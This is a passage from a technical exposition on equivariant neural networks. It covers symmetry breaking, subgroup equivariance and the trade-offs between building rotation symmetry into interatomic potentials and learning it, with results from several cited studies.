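
| Strength of the break, g | Training examples | Exactly equivariant model | Unconstrained model |
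|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| 0 | 512 | 0.44 | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 256 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 512 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

With 512 examples, the equivariant model's error almost doubled as the break grew, because no equivariant function can squash clouds along a fixed axis. The unconstrained model's error fell, because the squashing follows the same simple rule in every orientation, so the model can learn it from the wedge. The equivariant model still had the lower error in 24 of the 25 combinations of g and training-set size. In the remaining case (g = 0.8, 256 examples), the order reversed when Wang increased the number of runs from five to ten, but the difference was well within the noise.

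Imposing a symmetry that the task lacks can therefore still help on unseen orientations if the alternative is a network that extrapolates badly. But the evidence for this at large g is weak. None of the 25 differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. At g = 0.8, both models did little better than predicting no change, and their errors are not directly comparable because they were measured in different latent spaces. Inside the training wedge, the unconstrained model was more accurate at every value of g.

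Wang also tried adding an unconstrained network to the equivariant one and penalizing the size of the unconstrained network's output. With a weak penalty and g = 0.8, the combined model's error at the seen orientations was less than 1/200 of the exact model's. But its error at unseen orientations was 34 to 71 times its error at seen ones. The unconstrained network, which learned the asymmetric rule, also fitted patterns that held only at the seen orientations.

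The three-dimensional version of this test needed training clouds turned in many directions. Squashing along the vertical axis looks the same after any rotation about that axis, so if the clouds had been rotated only about the vertical, even the exactly equivariant model could have fitted the rule by treating the squashing direction as a property of the cloud, just as the network in the earlier example treated "down" as the direction of the mug's base.

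### Symmetric inputs

Even when the laws behind a task are perfectly symmetric, an equivariant model can fail on an input that is itself symmetric. If gx = x, then

f(x) = f(gx) = g f(x),

so g must leave the output unchanged too. The output has at least the symmetry of the input, as Xie and Smidt (2024) explain in *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets*.

The energy function U(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + 1 illustrates the problem. It has two minima, at x = 1 and x = −1, and replacing x with −x leaves it unchanged. A reflection-equivariant network that receives this function and predicts the position of a minimum must therefore output an m with m = −m, so m = 0. That is the top of the hump between the two minima, where U = 1.

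An unconstrained network trained to minimize squared error would also predict about 0 if the data contained both minima equally often, so the loss is partly responsible for averaging over valid answers. But if the data contained only positive solutions, the unconstrained network could learn to predict 1, while the equivariant one would still predict 0.

Magnets show two ways in which such asymmetric answers arise. When a magnetic material cools, the atoms in each small region align, magnetizing the region. In a strong external field, the regions tend to align with the field. Physicists call this explicit symmetry breaking, because the field makes one direction special. Without a field, each region is magnetized in a random direction, with all directions equally likely. This is called spontaneous symmetry breaking, and the set of possible outcomes is still symmetric even though each individual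 outcome is not.

An equivariant network can also make its outputs more symmetric than its inputs, which loses information. *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* (Lin, Cen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the network's feature types determine the smallest unavoidable increase. For example, suppose a network summarizes a square by a single arrow. A quarter turn leaves the square unchanged, so it must also leave the arrow unchanged, which means the arrow is zero. The zero arrow is unchanged by every rotation, so it contains no information about the square's orientation. A feature that turns four times as fast as the square would keep this information, because it returns to its starting value after each quarter turn and so can be nonzero. The paper also gives an algorithm that computes the increase and guidelines for choosing features that avoid harmful cases.

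### Adding an input that marks a direction

If the task has a special direction, a designer can give that direction to the network as an extra input. Let h be a network that is equivariant when x and an extra input v turn together, so that h(gx, gv) = g h(x, v). If v stays fixed, the model is f(x) = h(x, v). For any g that leaves v unchanged,

f(gx) = h(gx, v) = h(gx, gv) = g h(x, v) = g f(x).

Goel, Lim and colleagues (2026) give this proof in *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking*. If v is the direction of gravity, the model keeps its symmetry under rotations about the vertical but can respond differently to an upright mug and a tipped one. It can use v to predict the correct acceleration in every orientation, so the error floor disappears.

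The guarantee also becomes weaker. It covers the mug and gravity turning together, as when someone tilts the whole laboratory, but a tipped mug under ordinary gravity is on a different orbit from an upright one. If all the training mugs are upright, the base always points along v, so the data fit both acceleration toward the base and acceleration along v. Distinguishing the two requires training examples with tipped mugs.

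Designers do not always know which direction is missing from the input. *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) describes a method that uses the gradient of the loss to infer what type of extra input would break the symmetry. Another option is to relax the constraints on the layers so that the model learns during training how much symmetry to keep, but the model then loses its guarantee on transformed inputs.

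### Choosing among equivalent outcomes at random

Relaxing the constraints does not help with spontaneous symmetry breaking, because the data contain no preferred direction for the network to learn. Xie and Smidt instead give the equivariant network a randomly chosen object b as an extra input alongside x. They draw b from a set in which every symmetry of x except the identity changes every object.

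In the example with two minima, the set is {1, −1}. Reflection leaves the energy function unchanged but swaps 1 and −1, so the network only has to satisfy f(U, −b) = −f(U, b). It can output b, which gives each minimum half the time. The set of possible outputs is symmetric even though neither output is.

The set must also be the same for every input with the same symmetries. For a triangular prism standing on end, the set might consist of pairs of arrows, one pointing horizontally toward one of the three corners and the other pointing vertically up or down. Turning the prism by 180 degrees about its vertical axis gives a prism with the same symmetries, but the original horizontal arrows now point to the middles of its sides. The network would have to handle two copies of the same prism differently. Including the turned arrows in the set fixes this. Xie and Smidt derive the general condition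 and use it to find the smallest suitable sets.

Their method requires the program to detect the symmetry of each input. The loss must also accept all equivalent outcomes. Otherwise, training would penalize the network for choosing one minimum when the recorded example contained the other.

### Using a smaller group

A designer can also build in only the transformations that the task respects, such as quarter turns for the block near the walls of its table. This removes the error floor caused by the incorrect transformations, but also any guarantee about how the model behaves under them. Each group of transformations usually requires a different architecture.

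Goel and colleagues avoid this for reorderings by using one network that is equivariant to every permutation and adding an input whose symmetries are the ones they want to keep. This input is a table that labels every pair of positions, giving two pairs the same label if some reordering in the chosen group moves one onto the other. For a sequence of four items that may be reversed, the pair (1, 2) gets the same label as (4, 3), and only the reversal and the identity preserve all the labels. Ordinary positional encodings are an extreme case that leaves no symmetry.

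Labels on pairs cannot represent every group exactly. For example, the 12 reorderings of four items that use an even number of swaps can move any pair of different positions onto any other such pair, so all these pairs receive the same label. The network is therefore equivariant to all 24 reorderings, including the 12 that the designer wanted to exclude. Goel and colleagues report that their method can fail when the resulting group is much larger than the intended one.

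On a task that predicts the three-dimensional positions of 16 body joints from their positions in a picture, a model with no built-in symmetry had an error of 34.7. The error rose to 39.5 when the model was equivariant to swapping the whole left and right sides of the body, and to 47.5 when it was equivariant to swapping each of six left-right pairs separately. The error grew with the size of the group, and enforcing these symmetries appears to discard information that matters for real poses.

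On synthetic sequence tasks with known symmetries, by contrast, networks with the correct group learned faster and reached a lower loss than networks with no symmetry. In one task, finding the items that two lists have in common, Goel and colleagues deliberately left the swap of the two lists out of the group. After training, the labels for pairs of positions nearly had the missing symmetry. When the correct group is uncertain, it is therefore often safer to choose one that is too small, since a network may learn a missing symmetry from data but cannot unlearn one that its architecture enforces.

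## Building a symmetry in or learning it at scale

If a network can learn a missing symmetry from data, a designer with enough data could build in none and train an ordinary network on randomly transformed copies. Researchers disagree about whether large models still need exact symmetry under those conditions. The main testing ground is atomistic modelling, because both designs are used there for the same task. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, as a fast substitute for a quantum-mechanical calculation. The task certainly has rotation symmetry, and a training program can rotate every structure at random, so no orientation has to be missing from training.

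Lippmann and Hamprecht argue for building the symmetry in. An exact symmetry holds even for kinds of input absent from training, equivariant networks often need fewer examples, and physically consistent predictions help keep long simulations stable.

The argument against building a symmetry in is mostly about training efficiency. Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, note that an equivariant network completes fewer training steps per second than an ordinary one and may also improve less with each step. They cite slowdowns of 10 to 100 times, which they attribute partly to less optimized code. They recommend using whichever model reaches the lower error on held-out data in the same computing time. Applying this rule requires knowing how much of an ordinary network's error comes from its imperfect symmetry.

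### The share of the loss due to imperfect symmetry

To measure this, Shen and colleagues rotate an input, run the network and rotate the output back. An exactly equivariant network gives the same result z for every rotation. An ordinary network's results scatter around their average μ, which is exactly equivariant because it is an average over the whole group. If y is the correct answer and E stands for the average over rotations, then

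E‖z − y‖² = ‖μ − y‖² + E‖z − μ‖².

The cross term disappears because z − μ averages to zero. The last term is the part of the loss due to imperfect symmetry, and dividing it by the total loss gives its share.

Suppose the correct answer is 8, and a network predicts 9 in half of the poses and 11 in the other half. The squared errors are 1 and 9, so the average loss is 5. The average prediction, 10, has a squared error of 4, and the scatter around it adds 1. Imperfect symmetry therefore accounts for 20% of the loss. For other convex losses, such as cross-entropy, the paper measures this contribution as the average loss minus the loss of the average prediction, which is never negative.

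Shen and colleagues tracked this share on held-out data for three networks without full rotation symmetry. EScAIP predicts the forces on atoms. Proteína generates protein backbones by gradually turning random noise into a structure. VoxMol removes noise from molecules stored on a voxel grid. It trained with 16 rotations made of quarter turns, so its result does not cover the rotations in between.

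| Network | Share after 1,000–10,000 training steps | Share later in training |
|---|---|---|
| EScAIP | about 0.1% | rose to 0.3%, ended at 0.006% |
| Proteína | 2% or less | up to 6% after a million steps |
| VoxMol | about 2%, from 80% at the start | 5–10% after 50,000 steps |

The paper's headline figure of 2% or less is thus the low point of the curve for two of the three networks. In VoxMol, the symmetry error levelled off or shrank more slowly than the rest of the error, so its share of the total rose. Symmetry can therefore matter more as a model improves. When EScAIP was trained on only 500 or 5,000 examples, the symmetry error itself grew late in training.

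The early drop in symmetry error came at about the same number of steps for small and large training sets and for models with 1 million to 400 million parameters. Shen and colleagues attribute it to the symmetry error being easier to optimize than the rest of the loss. The condition number measures how unevenly a loss curves in different directions, and a high one slows gradient descent. After 500 steps, it was about 1,000 times lower for EScAIP's symmetry error than for the rest of its loss, 100 times lower for Proteína and 10 times lower for VoxMol. They computed the condition number for only a small subset of each network's weights, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

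EScAIP's architecture makes equivariance easier to learn. Every layer except the last uses only rotation-invariant features. The last layer multiplies each bond's direction by learned weights, with separate weights for the x, y and z components, and training only has to make the three sets equal for the network to be exactly equivariant. Proteína and VoxMol have no such structure, yet their share fell just as quickly.

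The share measures how much an ordinary network would gain from removing only its symmetry error, not how well an equivariant network would have learned the task. In the dipole experiment on QM9, the equivariant network had about half the error of a network trained on rotated copies. Some of that gap may exist because the equivariant network learned the chemistry better from the same molecules, and removing the other network's symmetry error would not close that part of the gap.

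### Counting the copies needed to learn a symmetry

In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) count how many transformed copies of a structure would cover each symmetry group at a resolution of about 0.1 ångström, to estimate how hard that symmetry is to learn. They use this resolution because they assume that a potential can change substantially when an atom moves that far.

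| Symmetry | Copies needed | How the count arises |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion through a point | 1 extra | the group has two members |
| Rotation | about 20,000 | patches on a sphere of radius 4 Å |
| Shifts in a periodic box 10 Å wide | about 1,000,000 | 100 positions along each axis |
| Reordering 30 neighbors | 30!, about 2.7 × 10³² | every possible order |

Outside a periodic box, covering every shift would take infinitely many shifted copies of each training example. Even inside one, a network that learned to ignore shifts would fail on coordinates beyond the range it trained on.

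The count for rotations covers only the positions of a single distant atom on a sphere. Rotations about the axis from the center to that atom leave it in place but can still move the others, and at the same resolution there are about 250 such rotations. Covering every orientation of the whole neighborhood would therefore take about 5 million copies, more than the million that Bigi and colleagues call impractical for shifts.

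Random rotations also cover the possibilities unevenly. If there are N patches and training draws n random copies, the expected fraction of patches that no copy reaches is about e^(−n/N). This is 37% after N draws and 0.7% after 5N. The uncovered fraction shrinks exponentially with n, but larger groups need more draws to reach the same coverage.

Trained networks need far fewer examples than this. When Shen and colleagues trained Proteína on about 200 proteins, the share reached its lowest point around the 53rd pass through the data, after roughly 10,600 rotated proteins. A network that responds smoothly to its input can interpolate between the orientations it has seen. Bigi and colleagues add that a large dataset contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations, even without added rotations. The counts are therefore more useful for judging whether learning a symmetry is feasible than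 for predicting how long training will take.

Almost all current potentials based on graph networks build in symmetry under reordering and shifts, because summing over neighbors and using differences of positions take almost no extra computation. Shen and colleagues make the same point about Transformers for sets, which only have to leave out the positional encoding to be symmetric under reordering. Researchers disagree about whether to build in rotation, because models can learn it from data and exactly symmetric layers take a lot of computation.

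### The price of exact layers

Combining features of high degree takes so much compute that designers have to stop at a low degree, which can leave a network unable to represent its target. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) shows why. In a crystal where an atom's neighbors are arranged with the symmetry of an octahedron, the vectors to the neighbors sum to zero, and the features of degree 2 and 3 are also zero. The lowest nonzero feature above degree 0 has degree 4. A network that stores only lower degrees loses the orientation of the surroundings and cannot recover it by multiplying features, because all its features above degree 0 are zero.

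They tested this on slightly disordered gold, whose atoms have nearly octahedral surroundings. The target was part of the matrix that describes the electrons, with components up to degree 6. They fitted MACE, a widely used equivariant network, to one structure of 64 atoms and tested it on 99 others. MACE could not fit components of degrees that its products of features could not produce. It could fit components of degrees that it produced only through products, but on new structures it often predicted them no better than a model that always outputs zero. It generalized only for components of degrees that it stored directly as features.

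This failure comes from truncation rather than from exact symmetry. An equivariant network that kept all the degrees generalized on every component, even when Abbott and colleagues shrank it to the size of the smallest unconstrained model in the comparison. Keeping all the degrees takes time and memory, however. Respecting mirror images as well as rotations multiplies the compute needed for the products by a further factor of four, unless the designer drops some of the features.

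*Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) is more favorable to exact models. It describes most potentials as versions of one mathematical expansion that can include the symmetry exactly. Cutting off the expansion at different points gives models whose compute requirements differ by a factor of more than 100, and those that need less compute are less accurate. Potentials with three to five layers approach the accuracy of deeper ones. An exact model can therefore be fast for energies and forces, which need only low degrees in the output. The compute argument against exact models is stronger for targets like the gold matrix.

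### Unconstrained potentials at scale

The main unconstrained model is the Point-Edge Transformer (PET). It uses ordinary attention to pass information between the vectors from an atom to its neighbors, and it learns rotations from randomly rotated and inverted training structures. Bigi and colleagues trained a 730-million-parameter version on large collections of materials and evaluated it on Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for identifying stable crystals. PET's F1 score, which combines missed crystals and false alarms, was 0.924, compared with 0.925 for eSEN, the best of the four other models in their comparison. PET had the lowest error on thermal conductivity, at 0.119 compared with 0.125 for NequIP, an equivariant network.

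On SPICE, a dataset of small molecules, PET had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven subsets and lower force errors on five. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because PET trained for three times as many passes through the data. Bigi and colleagues also had no training times for eSEN, so they inferred from how fast each model runs that the two used similar computing resources. They acknowledge that unconstrained models like PET need more passes because they also have to learn the symmetry.

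Fewer studies compare how the two designs scale. Shen and colleagues cite two, by Brehmer and colleagues (2025) and Mahan and colleagues (2024), as finding that the losses of equivariant and ordinary networks follow similar curves as scale increases. If that holds generally, scale alone won't settle which design is better, and the choice will depend on the resources each needs to reach a given loss. The newer studies scale up only unconstrained models. Abbott and colleagues trained PET at several sizes to predict dipoles, magnetic shielding and electron densities, and both the prediction error and the equivariance error fell as the network grew.

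The equivariance error remains non-negligible for some outputs. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, compared it with the model's total error, structure by structure, for a PET potential trained from scratch. The median ratio was 10% for energies, 26% for stresses and 31% for forces that the network outputs directly instead of computing them from the slope of the energy. Shen and colleagues report shares of a squared loss, so their figures should be compared with the squares of these ratios, which are 1% for energies and about 10% for direct forces. The two sets of results roughly agree.

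Domina and colleagues also found that symmetry does not improve steadily during training. For about the first 20 passes through the data, all the outputs behaved like quantities that rotation does not change, whatever the target. The forces then began, quite suddenly, to rotate with the structure. The directional part of the stress appeared only around the 200th pass. Its equivariance error started low, because an output near zero is trivially symmetric, and then rose. A low equivariance error early in training can therefore mean that the network has not yet learned that output.

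The three PET studies come from the laboratory that develops the model. PET's public benchmark results give some independent support, but leaderboards compare whole models, including their training data and tuning, so they can't isolate the effect of dropping the symmetry.

### A strict score for the same potentials

The rotation test of Hänseroth and Dreßler, described earlier, seems to contradict this. Its score is exp(−(a + b)), where a is how much rotation changes the energy (in meV) and b is how much it changes the forces (in meV per ångström), so larger changes give lower scores. They also tested mirror symmetry, using a crystal whose reflection symmetry requires one stress component to be zero. In that test, a score of 0.37 means that about 0.1% of the predicted stress has the wrong symmetry.

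| Potential | Rotation score | Mirror score |
|---|---|---|
| MACE-MPA-0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DPA-4-Pro | 0.994 | 0.035 |
| UMA-S-1p1 | 0.654 | 0.182 |
| EquiformerV2-31M-OAM | 0.020 | 0.159 |
| PET-OAM-XL | 0.000 | 0.301 |
| ORB-v3 (forces from the energy) | 0.000 | 0.422 |

The families that learn the symmetry and score near 0 are PET, ORB and AllScAIP. An equivariant design is not sufficient for a high score, since EquiformerV2 has one and scores low. One likely reason is that its activation step samples functions on a sphere.

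The scores are compatible with a 2% share of the loss because they depend on the absolute difference between predictions for two poses, while the share is relative to the total error. Suppose a potential's typical force error is 50 meV per ångström, and imperfect symmetry accounts for 2% of the squared loss. Its predictions then scatter around their average by √0.02 × 50, or about 7 meV per ångström, and two poses typically differ by √2 times as much, or about 10. Even with no change in energy, the score is exp(−10), or about 0.00005. The same potential can thus have a nearly negligible symmetry error by the standard of Shen and colleagues and fail this test completely.

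A score of 0.98, which most models with built-in symmetry exceed, means a + b is about 0.02. For a potential with the same typical error, the share of the loss would be less than a ten-millionth. The score uses a threshold of about 1 meV whatever the model's accuracy, so if the typical force error were 5 instead of 50, the same 2% share would give a score of about 0.37.

Rounding cannot explain the lowest scores. Each entry averages the scores for ten chemical elements, so an average shown as 0.000 means that a + b exceeded 5 for all ten. Unfamiliar inputs could explain some of the difference, though. Shen and colleagues tested molecules like those in the training data, whereas a bare cluster of 13 atoms may be unlike anything the potential trained on, and a learned symmetry might not hold as well there.

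Mirror symmetry takes only one extra copy of the training data to teach, the fewest of any symmetry, but DPA-4-Pro and PET-OAM-XL still miss the strict target. Their scores correspond to stresses in which the part with the wrong symmetry is about 0.3% and 0.1% of the total, respectively. Adding copies can teach a network an approximate symmetry but not an exact one.

### Where small errors accumulate

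Whether an error of a few meV matters depends on how the prediction is used. In a ranking of candidate materials, it seldom changes which crystal looks more stable, because the model's other errors are usually larger. In a simulation, it can act in the same direction at every step and accumulate.

If a model's predicted energy for an isolated molecule depends slightly on the molecule's orientation, the predicted forces, which are the slope of that energy, exert a net torque that no real molecule in empty space would feel. If two orientations differ by 5 meV, a simulation at room temperature (typical thermal energy 26 meV) visits the higher one about 0.82 times as often as the lower. With an exactly invariant model, it visits both equally often. Bigi and colleagues nevertheless find that unconstrained potentials often work in molecular dynamics without correction.

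Stress errors can have a similar effect on crystals. A shear stress that the crystal's symmetry forbids tilts the simulated cell a little at each step, and Hänseroth and Dreßler warn that the cell's angles slowly drift from their correct values.

Titanium shows how a tiny error can change the outcome of a calculation. In its body-centered cubic form, symmetry makes all the forces zero, even though the structure is unstable at low temperature. An exactly equivariant potential leaves the crystal in this form because its output has at least the symmetry of its input. With PET, small asymmetries in the predicted stress pushed the crystal into a more stable, close-packed structure. Bigi and colleagues call such symmetry breaking benign and possibly useful, since the starting structure was not a real minimum, but it would be a problem for a researcher who wanted the properties of the cubic form.

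They repeated the relaxation for 256,963 crystals and checked how many kept their original symmetry. When the software tolerated deviations of up to 0.01 ångström, 70% did so with forces computed from the energy and 16% with direct forces. At 0.1 ångström, the figures were 88% and 81%, so most of the deviations were very small. An automated workflow that uses the stricter tolerance would still treat many of these crystals as different materials.

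Exact symmetry doesn't guarantee a stable simulation either. Hänseroth and Dreßler tuned a small MACE potential on 572 calculations for one material, leaving all its weights free to change. The tuned potential still passed the rotation and mirror tests to within rounding error, and it had the lowest force error of the three versions they tuned. But when they used it to simulate a sulfur crystal, the simulated crystal heated to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps, and its coordinates became meaningless at step 140. The tuning had damaged the parts of the potential that the narrow dataset did not constrain, and exact symmetry does not prevent such damage.

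### Averaging over rotations after training

An unconstrained network does not have to keep its symmetry error. The group averaging described earlier also works after training, and it moves the prediction toward μ. With n independent random rotations, the expected squared error is

‖μ − y‖² + (1/n) E‖z − μ‖²,

so the part due to imperfect symmetry falls as 1/n. If that part is 6% of the loss, as in the worst case for Proteína, ten rotations reduce the total loss by 5.4% and the full average would reduce it by 6%. Further runs bring almost nothing, because averaging cannot touch the first term.

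If the unconstrained network is ten times as fast as the exactly symmetric one, it can average over ten rotations in the same time. Bigi and colleagues averaged over a fixed grid of rotations and compared the results with single runs of the same potential.

| Forces and averaging | Stable-crystal accuracy | Thermal conductivity error | Geometry error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the energy, single run | 0.975 | 0.119 | 0.070 |
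| From the energy, averaged | 0.977 | 0.119 | 0.060 |
| Direct, single run | 0.973 | 0.216 | 0.099 |
| Direct, averaged | 0.976 | 0.197 | 0.072 |

Averaging barely changed the classification of crystals but reduced the geometry error by 14% and 27%. PET's benchmark results above include this averaging, so the network that matched the equivariant models had its symmetry errors partly corrected. Averaging over a finite grid also leaves some error. For the cubic titanium crystal, it delayed but did not prevent the collapse.

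Molecular dynamics allows a method that needs less computation. The program rotates the structure to a new random orientation at every time step, predicts the forces once and rotates them back. Each step still has a symmetry error, but its direction keeps changing, so the errors tend to cancel over many steps. Bigi and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible.

Abbott and colleagues averaged up to eight separately trained networks and plotted the equivariance error against a line falling as 1/√N, where N is the number of networks. This is the rate expected if the networks' symmetry errors are independent, and at that rate eight networks would have about 35% of the error of one. For a small finite group, averaging over the group's transformations can make the symmetry exact. For example, averaging a prediction over a structure and its inverted copy makes it exactly symmetric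 under inversion, apart from rounding, for twice the computation.

All these repairs assume that the network has already trained on every orientation, since bad predictions from unseen ones would spoil the average.

### When to build a symmetry in

The atomistic results suggest first asking whether training could adequately sample the transformations. It could not do so for reorderings of more than a few items or for shifts over an unlimited range. Building in these symmetries exactly also usually takes little computation, because sums and differences suffice, so there is little reason to learn them in any field. There is also little reason to learn rotation symmetry when the correct output is a single number that rotation leaves unchanged and a model can work from distances and angles.

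Sampling has other obstacles besides size. A frozen, pretrained model can't train on new copies, but a wrapper around it avoids this problem. Rotated photographs have the black corners described earlier, which a built-in symmetry avoids.

Building the symmetry in is also better when a guarantee is needed, because the average loss can be low even if the loss in a rare pose is high. Suppose a network's loss is 1 in almost every pose but 201 in one pose out of 10,000. The rare pose raises the average loss by only 0.02, so imperfect symmetry accounts for about 2% of the average, the same as for a network with a small error in every pose. A test with ten random rotations per input would miss the rare pose 99.9% of the time. Smooth networks are unlikely to behave this way, but only an exactly symmetric construction rules it out, even when an adversary picks the pose.

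Learning the symmetry makes more sense when random copies cover the whole group, average error is what matters, and exact layers would take up most of the computation. Rotation in large atomistic models often meets these conditions, especially for outputs of high degree. The designer still has to measure the equivariance error on inputs like those the model will receive in use, and again after any further training, because fine-tuning can damage a learned symmetry. It cannot damage one that follows from how the network stores its weights, as the MACE example showed.

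Most designs mix the two approaches. PET builds in shifts and reorderings and learns rotations and inversion. Other potentials build in rotations and learn only inversion, which leaves less to learn than rotations would because the inversion group has just two members. A designer can decide separately for each symmetry, weighing the work of making it exact against the harm from the error that remains if a network learns it.
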